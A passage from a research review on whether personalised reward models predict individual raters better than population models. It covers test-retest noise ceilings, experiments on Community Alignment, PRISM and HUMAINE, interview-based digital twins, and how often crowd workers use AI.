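If every repeat is independent, the standard error of A is √(A(1 − A)/n), where n is the number of repeats. With A at 80% and 1,600 repeats, this is one percentage point, so the 95% margin of error is about two points. The 500 repeats in Ghafouri and colleagues' costed example would give a margin of 3.5 points. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 75 comparisons and 68% overall agreement, so its margin would be nearly 11 points even if every comparison were independent.

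But repeats from the same person are not independent, because some people are more consistent than others. Suppose raters' personal retest rates have a standard deviation of 10 points around 80%:

| Raters | Repeats per rater | Total repeats | Margin of error for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 5.3 points |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 2.9 points |
| 175 | 20 | 3,500 | 2.0 points |

Recruiting more raters therefore helps more than asking each one for more repeats. Results also cluster by pair, since everyone is less consistent on close calls. The researchers can account for both kinds of clustering by repeatedly drawing random samples of raters and pairs from their data and measuring how much A varies.

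Twenty repeats are too few to measure one person's consistency precisely. For someone whose true rate is 80%, the margin of error is about 18 points. Dividing each model's accuracy by its own rater's estimated A would make some scores much too high and others much too low, so it is better to average accuracy and A across raters before dividing.

A study could have 175 raters each judge 100 training pairs and 20 test pairs, then judge the test pairs again later. With 350 test pairs in total, ten raters would judge each one. The study would need 24,500 judgements, which would cost $12,250 at the 50 cents each that Ghafouri and colleagues assume. It would estimate B to within about two or three points.

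That is not quite precise enough to confirm the smallest gain in the earlier example. If A is 80% and B is 65%, each with a margin of two points, the guaranteed gain of 2.6 points has a margin of about 2.7, so it could be zero. Comparing the models directly needs less data, because they predict the same choices and only the choices where their predictions differ affect the result. If the individual and population models differ on 15% of choices, about 1,700 independent test choices would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.6 points. Clustering would raise that number too.

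## Do individual models beat a population model on AI responses?

Individual models have so far done little better than population models at predicting real people's choices between AI responses. They have done much better with simulated raters, whose tastes researchers wrote into the data. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives one reason for building individual models, which is that a single reward model may suppress minority preferences. But an individual model can help someone in a minority only if it learns something about them that also holds for new responses.

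### One shared direction and a deviation for each rater

Eldagla and colleagues ran a test close to the protocol above, but without the repeated judgements. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), starts from Skywork, an existing reward model. Just before scoring a response, Skywork represents the prompt and response as a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. RBD keeps the embedding fixed and learns new ways to turn it into a score.

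The simplest way is to multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. A set of 4,096 weights is called a direction. RBD learns a few directions that all raters share (between one and 20 in these experiments) and combines them differently for each rater:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is the embedding, V contains the shared directions, w̄ is the population's weight on each direction, and δ_u is rater u's deviation from those weights. Training adjusts V, w̄ and every δ_u together to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. A penalty on large deviations keeps each rater's weights close to the population's unless that rater's choices are strong evidence for different ones. The weights can be negative, so the same trait can raise a response's score for one rater and lower it for another.

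The researchers used data from 200 Community Alignment raters, each with at least 50 usable pairs in English. Skywork's own score predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and RBD predicted 67.0%. This gain came from learning what the raters had in common. The researchers checked this by setting every deviation to zero, which leaves one shared direction for everybody. Compared with that shared model, the individual terms lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs (0.19 points).

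Eldagla and colleagues also predicted each rater's choices using a direction fitted to someone else. It predicted them about as well as the rater's own direction. The same was true for 1,029 raters in PRISM. A shared direction raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3% in one run, but the individual terms gave no reliable benefit.

Removing the penalty on deviations made no difference, so the penalty does not explain the result. The individual terms also did not improve predictions for the 141 Community Alignment raters with at least 200 pairs, or for the 37 with at least 250.

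The researchers then tried adding new raters. They fitted the shared parts of the model to 140 people, froze them, and learned only a deviation for each of the other 60:

| Pairs from each new rater | Skywork's own score | Shared direction | Shared direction plus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

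With five or ten pairs, the deviations mostly fitted noise. Even with 50, they predicted a new rater's choices no better than the shared direction did.

These raters supplied less information than the number of pairs suggests. The median rater in the main experiment had 225 pairs. Each choice produced three pairs, so these probably came from about 75 choices, close to the median of 67 that Zhang and colleagues report. The researchers kept 40% of the data for tuning and testing, leaving about 45 choices from which to learn that rater's taste. PRISM has about a tenth as much data per rater.

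The experiment could also have missed a small gain. If the deviations changed the predicted winner in 5% of the 9,010 test pairs, the difference in accuracy on one split would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, and more after allowing for pairs that came from the same choice. The variation between runs does not include all of this uncertainty, because it does not show how much the result depends on which 200 people were sampled.

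### The formatting error behind LoRe's figures

RBD builds on LoRe (Low-Rank Reward Modeling), a method that Bose and colleagues published in 2025 with much more encouraging results. LoRe also combines shared directions using personal weights, but its weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's code on corrected data from Community Alignment, it did 3.2 points worse than Skywork's own score. It fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, which suggests it had memorised the training pairs. RBD fitted 72.5% of its training choices and predicted 67% of the held-out ones.

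The correction concerned LoRe's published code, which stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the model surrounded by brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation in both the training and test data. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. They say private correspondence with LoRe's creators indicates that this error affected the published figures.

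The noise ceiling is a quick check for errors like this. By the earlier formula, a model can predict 98% of choices only if raters repeat at least 96% of their answers. In the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68%. So 98% accuracy on human preferences is a reason to look for a leak before crediting personalisation.

### Could RBD have missed real taste?

A result of zero means little unless the method can detect individual taste when it exists. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by adding artificial tastes to the data.

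In one control, they invented 60 raters who each liked some traits and disliked others, out of a set of ten. A language model wrote 1,200 responses that varied in these traits, and all the invented raters judged pairs from the same pool. This matters because if each rater had seen only responses written for them, a model could have succeeded by spotting those responses, without learning that raters wanted different things. On one split of the data, the results were:

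| Predictor | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork's own score | 48% |
| One direction for everyone | 52% |
| The rater's own fitted direction | 91% |
| The direction the researchers planted | 100% |

A rater's own direction beat another rater's by an average of 40 points over four runs, so RBD can find strong individual tastes. It was worse at telling similar raters apart, since about half of them got a direction closer to another rater's planted taste than to their own.

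For the other control, the researchers planted a preference in real PRISM data by altering the response embeddings. One group of raters always favoured a certain direction in the embedding space, and the other always opposed it. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy was 54% without the planted preference and 83% with it. This shows that PRISM has enough data per rater to reveal a preference of this kind.

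But the planted taste was very easy to find. The researchers made the two responses in each pair differ along the chosen direction by half the typical distance between two PRISM embeddings. Along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, two real responses differ by only about 1/64 of the distance between them (64 is the square root of 4,096), so the planted difference was about 32 times the usual size. The only other nonzero strength they report was eight times larger, so these controls do not show how weak a taste RBD can detect.

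Both controls also share a limitation that may matter more. The researchers defined the planted tastes using the embedding, so it was bound to contain the information needed to predict them. Real people might care about a trait that Skywork's embedding barely represents. If half of raters love a trait and half hate it, training a model to give one score does little to make its embedding represent that trait.

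### Reward features and simulated raters

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence that this happens. The Google DeepMind team also gave each rater a personal weighting of shared features, but they trained the language model itself to produce the features instead of using a fixed embedding. The training data identified which rater made each choice. To adapt the model to a new rater, they froze the features and learned only that person's weights.

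The reward-feature model was tested on simulated raters, whose tastes could be controlled. Each rater either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible raters. Raters always chose the response with the higher total score, based on those likes and dislikes. After seeing ten choices from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices.

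The researchers also took a standard reward model, trained without rater identities, and refitted its final layer to each new rater. This did no better than the unpersonalised model. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters cannot capture how raters differ. RBD relies on features of that kind, so its failure on real data may be partly due to the embedding. The refitting may also have failed because the final layer had too many weights to learn from ten examples.

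Two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in their prompts. This is weak evidence on whether language models can infer human tastes, because few people choose between answers based on their adverbs, and both models are now old.

Barreto and colleagues also used the scores to choose among up to 40 responses to a prompt. The more candidates there were, the more often the simulated raters preferred the personalised model's choice, which is what the earlier poem model would predict.

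In a more realistic experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters, eight in one dataset and ten in another. Each took a turn as the unfamiliar rater. They kept only the examples on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. With 50 choices from the new rater, the reward-feature model matched or beat the unpersonalised one in most cases. The researchers expect a larger advantage with real people, because each reward model already averages over many people's tastes.

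Real people sometimes change their minds, but a reward model scores the same response the same way every time. Its test-retest agreement is therefore 100%, as it is for the raters defined by 13 properties. When a model predicts 70% of such a rater's choices, the other 30% are all prediction errors. With real people, 70% might be close to the best possible result. Removing examples on which raters broadly agreed also made personalisation look more useful than it would be on ordinary data.

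A benchmark's "oracle" can be misleading for the same reason. An oracle is a predictor given the information used to define the correct answers, such as the planted direction that scored 100% for the invented raters. On Personalized RewardBench, which tests how well reward models follow individual preferences, models score about 70% to 75% while the oracle is nearly perfect. The oracle's score shows that the benchmark's answers follow from the information it has, but it is not a human noise ceiling because it does not measure how often a person would choose the same response twice. Models clearly have room to improve on the benchmark, but that does not mean they could predict an actual person's choices almost perfectly.

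Barreto and colleagues' theoretical results also bear on how to collect data from real people. They derive a limit on how far a model's training loss can be from its loss across the population. If the number of raters is fixed, collecting more comparisons from each rater cannot reduce this limit to zero. If the total number of comparisons is fixed, the limit is tightest when every comparison comes from a different rater. Collecting data this way is useful for learning shared features, but testing individual models still requires many choices from at least some raters.

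### A small gain with real raters

Community Alignment contains some evidence of stable individual taste. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) broke the differences between responses into 32 features that people can understand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair of responses using only a few features (here about four), and had a language model put each feature into words. They then estimated how much each feature's effect on choices varied between raters.

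Raters differed most over whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. The effect of this feature had a standard deviation of 0.42 between raters, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

To test whether this could improve predictions, they fitted a population model to the half of raters who had made the fewest judgements. For each of the other raters, they then adjusted only the weight on paragraphs versus lists, using between one and 16 of that rater's conversations. They measured AUC on the rater's remaining conversations. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the outcome happened than to a randomly chosen case where it did not, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. With 16 conversations, the adjustment raised AUC by 1.1 percentage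 points, a small but statistically significant gain.

There are several possible reasons why this worked when RBD's deviations did not. One weight is much easier to learn from a few dozen choices than a whole set of weights, and Movva and colleagues used a general text embedding instead of one from a reward model. AUC can also rise when accuracy does not. If a model learns that someone only slightly prefers lists, it might predict a 60% chance that they choose the list instead of 80%. This can improve the ranking of cases, but the model still predicts that they will choose the list.

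Some of the gain may not come from modelling individual preferences. The researchers fitted the population model to people who made few judgements and tested it on people who made many. If the busier raters as a group felt differently about lists, each personal adjustment would partly capture that shared difference. Using another busy rater's weight as a control would show how much of the gain this explains. The researchers separately estimated that the effect varies between raters, so a shared difference is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

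A preference for paragraphs is also far from the aesthetic tastes Gwern had in mind, and a user could just ask for paragraphs. Movva and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a developer can personalise formatting without personalising political content, which avoids showing people only views they already hold.

### HUMAINE's limit of 66%

The largest of these studies is HUMAINE, run by Prolific, which also recruited PRISM's participants. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about anything they like, compares them on four qualities, including task performance and trust, and picks an overall winner or declares a tie. *The State of HUMAINE* reports that 23,707 people in the UK and the US had cast 50,769 decisive votes by June 2026.

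The researchers predicted these votes from measurable properties of the conversations, including length, structure, flattery, and quality scores from a language model. These predictions were about 66% accurate, and adjusting the method changed that by no more than half a percentage point. Predictions from text embeddings were about 59% accurate.

Information about the rater hardly improved predictions. When a language model read both conversations and predicted which one the rater preferred, adding the rater's own past reasoning changed its accuracy by about one point. Sorting raters into hidden groups with different preferences gave no improvement. Prolific concludes that people mostly agree about which response is better but differ in how they decide.

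This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because most of these raters had almost no history to learn from. They cast an average of about two decisive votes each. Only 9,681 had made two or more comparisons, and 2,386 had made five or more. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiment, adapting a model to a new rater with five or ten pairs made its predictions worse. Participants also judge responses in their own conversations, so the researchers cannot directly measure how often two people would agree about the same text.

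A rater's history was much more useful for predicting whether they would choose a winner or declare a tie, raising AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. Evidently, some people are consistently more willing than others to call a tie. This habit is not a preference for one kind of response, so a model that learned it could predict a rater's answers better without getting better at predicting which response they prefer. Studies that drop ties before training, as most developers do, cannot detect the habit.

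Prolific found a similar pattern in how people reached their decisions. Some votes went to a model that was favoured on nearly every quality, and others to a model that had lost on at least one. People who had made one kind of decision were 2.7 times as likely as chance to make the same kind again. For the most frequently compared pairs of models, the share of wins differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between kinds of decision. But the researchers identify the kind of decision from the ratings themselves, as they acknowledge, so it cannot be used to predict the vote.

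### Does 65% of the variance mean a 65% ceiling?

Prolific also uses factor analysis to argue that 66% is close to the limit. This method looks for hidden quantities that would explain why several measurements rise and fall together. Prolific applied it to the five answers in each vote (the four qualities and the overall winner). A single factor explained 65% of the variance, which suggests that people form one general impression and let it influence all five answers.

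That part is reasonable, but Prolific then treats 65% as a natural ceiling on accuracy and says the match with 66% is "probably not a coincidence". The 65% measures how closely five answers given at the same time move together, while the 66% measures how often a model correctly predicts the winner, so neither figure determines the other.

Suppose participants tossed a coin to choose between two AI models, then favoured the chosen one in all five answers. One factor would explain 100% of the variance, but no preference model could predict more than half of the votes. Now suppose participants always picked the AI model that made fewer factual errors as the overall winner, while their other four answers were unrelated to that choice and to each other. The largest factor would explain only about a fifth of the variance, but a preference model that could count errors would predict every overall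 winner.

The similarity between 65% and 66% is no evidence that prediction has reached its limit, even if Prolific is right that one general impression drives the answers. If the impression and the rest of each answer follow normal distributions, and all five answers depend on the impression equally, someone who knew a participant's impression exactly would name the winner about 80% of the time, not 65%. A model could score below 80% if it couldn't work out the impression from the conversation, or above 80% if it learned something else that affects the overall vote.

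### What a null result shows without a retest

Prolific says a test-retest study is needed and plans to run one, but had not done so when it published these results. Repeating a HUMAINE comparison is harder than repeating a choice between two texts, because participants may remember how they voted if they reread their old conversations, and will get different responses if they talk to the models again.

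Without repeats, the accuracy of a model gives only a weak lower limit on how consistent its raters are. For RBD to predict 67% of choices in Community Alignment, the raters must repeat at least 56% of their answers, if the answers are independent. Anything from there to 100% is compatible with the result, and the implications vary widely:

| Test-retest agreement | Ceiling for individual models | Room for improvement on 67% |
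|---|---|---|
| 57% | 57% to 68.7% | At most 2 points |
| 70% | 70% to 81.6% | 3 to 15 points |
| 80% | 80% to 88.7% | 13 to 22 points |

In the first case, raters are so inconsistent that no individual model could do much better, and we should expect no gain. In the last case, the model misses a lot of stable judgement, some of which could still be shared opinion. Eldagla and colleagues' shared direction reached 70.5% in a separate run on Community Alignment, so the population model in their main experiment probably had room to improve too.

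Researchers could help narrow this down by calculating between-rater agreement from the 2,582 Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged, which would give a better lower limit on test-retest agreement. They would need new judgements from the same people to measure how far test-retest agreement exceeds between-rater agreement, and so to learn whether these raters have stable differences that RBD's individual terms failed to turn into better predictions.

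## Has any model predicted people about as well as they repeat themselves?

The best models have come within about four percentage points of people's own consistency on survey questions, but on economic games and unfamiliar questions they have done little or no better than a model that treats everyone alike. All of these tests used surveys, games or psychology experiments, and none used choices between AI responses.

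The size of the achievement depends on what a model could score without knowing anything about individuals. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers, and the commonest answer to each question is right 64% of the time. A model that gives everybody the commonest answer then has a normalised accuracy (its accuracy divided by people's own consistency) of 64/80, or 80%. A model that gets 72% right has a normalised accuracy of 90%, although it has covered only half the distance from the commonest answer to people's own consistency. A more informative measure is therefore

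share of the gap closed = (model − commonest answer) / (retest − commonest answer)

This gives 0% for the most common answer and 50% for the second model. The score can exceed 100% because retest agreement is not a strict upper limit. It is unreliable when the gap is only a few points.

### Two-hour interviews and a two-week retest

The best-known study is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which Park and colleagues released in 2024. They recruited 1,052 adults in the United States, each of whom talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer asked questions that sociologists had written about people's lives, work, money and politics, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for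 real money. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person would. In the 2024 version, which used GPT-4o, the simulations matched 68.85% of participants' GSS answers, and participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Simulations given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71.

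A 2026 revision removes survey questions that nearly repeat something in the interview, uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares the results with the commonest answer:

| Method | GSS accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
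| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model fine-tuned on participants' responses | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

So the model did learn something about individuals from the interviews, and it predicted their answers better than always guessing the most common answer could. But a model with no information about the individuals is already three quarters as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers, and adding demographics barely helps.

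The revision also shows that the original comparison made the interview simulations look too good. With GPT-4o, the simulations from demographics were right only 56.2% of the time on the revised set of questions, which is worse than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview simulations were right 65.6% of the time, more than nine points better than demographics but only about six points better than the most common answer. They closed 31% of the gap.

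The newer model raised accuracy by about four points for every kind of simulation. The gain was only 0.2 points larger for simulations with interviews and survey answers than for those with demographics alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The newer model seems better at predicting how people answer in general, but not much better at using information about a particular person.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the simulations resembled their own participants or a generic respondent. For 200 participants, they compared each simulation's answers with the participant's and with those of a generic simulation, which had no personal information. The demographic simulations matched the generic one 75% of the time and the participant 61%. Simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the generic one 64% of the time and the participant 73%.

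Models could still improve on these results. With a retest rate of 79.5%, the best possible accuracy could be as high as about 89%, by the reasoning used earlier for the noise ceiling. The combined simulation is also further from people's own consistency on second-round answers, where its accuracy was 70.7%, nearly nine points below the retest rate.

After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers founded Simile, which sells this kind of simulation. The interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot fully check how much participants had already revealed about their survey answers in them.

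### The games, where an average did as well

Simulations given richer information about participants predicted their choices in the economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger, no better than simulations given demographics. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on average between rounds. Predicting the sample's average choice gave an error of 0.28, and the simulations' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29.

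The fine-tuned model reached 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer. This is possible because the median, not the average, is the best single guess when errors count in proportion to their size. If most people share half the money and a few share nothing, guessing half for everyone is exactly right for most of them, while guessing the average is slightly wrong for almost everyone. A fair test therefore has to compare the model with the best single answer for the scoring rule. Otherwise, a model may appear to predict individual differences when it only uses a better constant.

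Personality was more predictable. On a 1-to-5 scale, predicting with the sample average gave an error of 0.65, the combined simulation gave 0.47, and participants' own retest gave 0.30. The simulation therefore closed about half of the gap between the sample average and the retest.

### High scores without individual knowledge

The 2024 analysis includes results for each GSS question, and these show how little a normalised accuracy can reveal. The last column below is the correlation across people, which is positive if the simulations tend to give higher answers for the participants who gave higher answers themselves:

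| Question | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does your household own or rent its home? | 94% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| May a police officer hit someone who swears at them? | 94% | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Should same-sex couples have the right to marry? | 53% | 0.69 | 0.60 |

For the first two questions, the simulations seem to predict participants' answers as well as participants repeat them. The simulations could tell who owned a home because the interview had covered it. They could not tell who would answer the police question differently, but they scored well because nearly everyone gave the same answer. The simulations could tell supporters of same-sex marriage from opponents quite well, but that question had the worst score of the three. Participants could choose among several degrees of agreement, and the simulations often picked the wrong one.

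Correlations can also mislead, depending on how researchers calculate them. For personality and the games, the main results from Park and colleagues correlate each participant's answers with the simulation's answers across traits or games. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a simulation that gives everyone this typical pattern will correlate well with most individuals. With GPT-4o, the interview simulations had an average correlation of 0.51 with each participant across the five games. But within each game, the correlation across people was between 0.03 and 0.12, so the simulations predicted which games bring out generosity but hardly predicted which players are generous.

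In the revised study, the combined simulation's predictions of personality had a raw correlation of 0.86, while the participants' retest correlation was 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.91, so the simulation predicted people less well than they repeated themselves. The study reports a normalised correlation of 1.00 because the researchers divided the two correlations for each participant before averaging, which exaggerates some scores. For example, if a simulation correlates at 0.8 with someone whose own two rounds correlate at only 0.4, that person adds a 2.0 to the average.

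### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

A team at Columbia University built a public alternative, *Twin-2K-500*, in which 2,058 people answered 500 questions over three sessions, covering their background, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. In a fourth session, two weeks after the third, they repeated 88 questions from classic experiments on biased judgement and from a study of what they would buy at different prices. The researchers gave a language model each person's other answers and asked it to predict these 88. Such models of individual people are often called digital twins.

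The twins scored 71.7% and people's retests scored 81.7%, so the twins' normalised accuracy was 88%. Later papers repeat this 88% figure, including *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which builds twins from existing socio-economic surveys. But because of the partial credit mentioned earlier, random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% of the retest score.

Random guessing is also a weak comparison. If people's answers are spread evenly along a scale, a random guess scores 67% on average under this scoring, and always choosing the midpoint scores 75%. *Twin-2K-500* does not compare its twins with the best single answer for everyone, and some of its results suggest the twins often gave nearly the same answer as one another. In a question about a risky vaccine, 45% of people refused it but only 4% of the twins did. In a choice between lotteries, people were divided, but every twin took the safer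 option.

The same group then ran a much harder test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the original participants to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, creativity and sharing news. They preregistered 164 outcomes and asked the twins the same questions. They also made simpler versions of the twins, with less information about each person:

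| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| None (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Giving the twins more than 500 answers about a person raised their accuracy by 1.4 points over giving them no personal information, and by an insignificant 0.2 points over giving them only demographics. Correlation improved more clearly, so the twins captured some of the differences between people, but it remained low. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

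Peng and colleagues did not compare the twins with the average human answer, but judging by their figures, the average would probably have been more accurate. For an outcome with a typical correlation of 0.2, even a perfectly scaled prediction could reduce the squared error by only 4% compared with predicting the average for everyone. The twins' average answer also missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which adds about 12% to the squared error. This comparison is a little unfair to the twins, since nobody knows the average answer to a new question until some people have answered it, although a developer who trains on preference data does have those answers.

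Participants answered the new studies only once, so their own inconsistency could explain part of the weak correlation, but probably not most of it. A correlation of 0.2 would be the best possible only if people's answers on two occasions correlated at just 0.04.

### Why did interviews do better than twins?

The choice of language model does not explain the difference. In Park's study, GPT-4o predicted people well from their interviews, while Peng and colleagues got no better results from newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, than from GPT-4.1.

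A more likely reason is that Park's simulations had information closer to the questions. For example, the GSS includes questions about abortion in seven different circumstances. Each prompt covered at most four questions, and the survey simulations lost access only to those, so they could still see how the person had answered related ones. The 2024 version included a stricter test on 100 participants, which removed every question in the same category as the one being predicted. Normalised accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o survey simulations in the revised analysis. The two tests differ in other ways, but we would expect this drop if much of the accuracy came from related questions.

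Interviews have a similar advantage. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts directly state the answers to about one in ten GSS questions and provide a basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For example, a language model can infer that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. The interview gives it much less evidence of how someone will react to an unfamiliar article or product.

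### Correcting a classifier's score

An earlier paper, *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), by Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, uses rater inconsistency to correct the measured accuracy of classifiers, which sort items into categories such as toxic and harmless. Michael Bernstein co-wrote it and later worked on the interview simulations.

A simple example shows why the correction matters. Suppose 75% of raters consider a comment toxic and 25% do not, but each rater gives the opposite of their real opinion 10% of the time. Then 70% of the labels are "toxic". A classifier that labels the comment toxic scores 100% against the majority label but only 70% against individual labels. If asked twice, these raters would give the same answer 82% of the time, from which a researcher can work out the 10% error rate and recover the 75%. Allowing for inconsistency therefore raises the classifier's score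 from 70% to 75%, still far below 100%, because the other 25% of raters really do disagree and no single label can match both groups.

The calculation assumes that everyone slips equally often. People probably slip more on borderline comments, so using one rate for all comments would overcorrect the easy ones and undercorrect the borderline ones.

### From surveys to AI outputs

The method of Park's study carries over to preference raters better than its results do. The study shows that researchers can get about a thousand people to answer a long set of questions twice, but many dropped out. Of the 1,458 people whom the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first round, 1,052 completed the second. If those who returned were more careful than those who didn't, their measured consistency would overstate the consistency of raters in general.

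Always guessing the most common answer works as a baseline for survey questions because everyone sees the same options. Two AI responses usually appear in random order, so always choosing the one on the left would be right only about half the time. The equivalent baseline is to choose the response that most raters prefer in each pair or, if few people have judged the pair, the one that a good population model predicts. Individual reward models have so far improved little on this baseline.

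Choices between AI responses probably resemble the questions in the new studies by Peng and colleagues more than those in the GSS, because the rater is reacting to a text they have never seen and none of their earlier statements contains the answer. In those studies, correlations were lower when the question asked for a positive or negative evaluation, and lower still when different participants saw different material. Both conditions apply to most preference datasets.

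The better results with related survey questions suggest that a person's past choices between similar responses are likely to be more useful than facts about their life. A short interview about what they like in an answer might add something that their choices do not show. In Park's study, interviews and survey answers predicted people about equally well alone, and combining them raised accuracy by roughly three points. Removing 80% of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the interviews could have been much shorter. It is unknown whether the same would hold for taste in writing or images, because people may find it harder to describe what they like in a poem than to say whether they have a job.

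## How do cheating and automated raters distort the test?

The test works only if each account belongs to one person who reads both responses and gives their own answer. Some raters click without reading, and others let a chatbot answer for them. These habits can make people look more or less consistent than they are, and can make a model of an individual rater look successful when it has learned nothing about anyone's taste.

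### How many raters use AI?

The best-known estimate of how often crowd workers use language models dates from June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries, depending on how strict the classifier was. They had only 46 summaries from 44 workers, so the estimate ranges from 20% to 61% once margins of error are included.

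A month later, the same group and others tried to discourage the practice among 720 Prolific workers doing a similar task (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). Estimated use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use language models and showed them the abstract as an image. Only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the strictest checks admitted to using one, so asking people afterwards would have missed most of this use.

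Both studies are over three years old, and they used a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Researchers still report the problem with written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had paid crowds for free text, 44 had seen workers use language models. That is the share of researchers who had seen it happen, not the share of workers who did it, and researchers who had met the problem were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in the survey itself.

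Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations during a Prolific task that helped to answer it. About 68% had used ChatGPT this way at least once. But it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The rate did not rise detectably between December 2022 and February 2026.

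The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of these people also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. It could also be lower, because many Prolific workers rarely use ChatGPT. The measured rate is still reassuring for PRISM and HUMAINE, which both recruited through Prolific.

Other platforms can be far worse. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in mid-2025. They suspected 8% of Prolific participants and 84% of MTurk participants of using a language model. They relied on evidence of copying and pasting and on participants' own admissions, so some of the MTurk cases may be people who ticked "yes" without reading the question.

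Fully automated accounts seem to be rarer than people who consult a chatbot, although the estimates conflict. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automation in 11% to 16% of MTurk respondents and at most 1% elsewhere. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Inattentive people may fail such tests more often at home than in front of a researcher, in which case the higher figures overstate automation.

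Prolific funded the ten-platform study and employs two of its authors. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the detector.

Reports show that some contractors who train commercial models cheat, but nobody has published a comparable rate for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several had lost their jobs for using AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays one worker's claim that colleagues use it "all the time". Mercor, a firm that supplied two of the workers Cox interviewed, says it bans the practice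 and removes anyone it catches. Futurism describes internal documents from Scale AI, another supplier, about gibberish and GPT-written reasoning in a project for Google in 2023 and 2024.

### Are choices different from writing?

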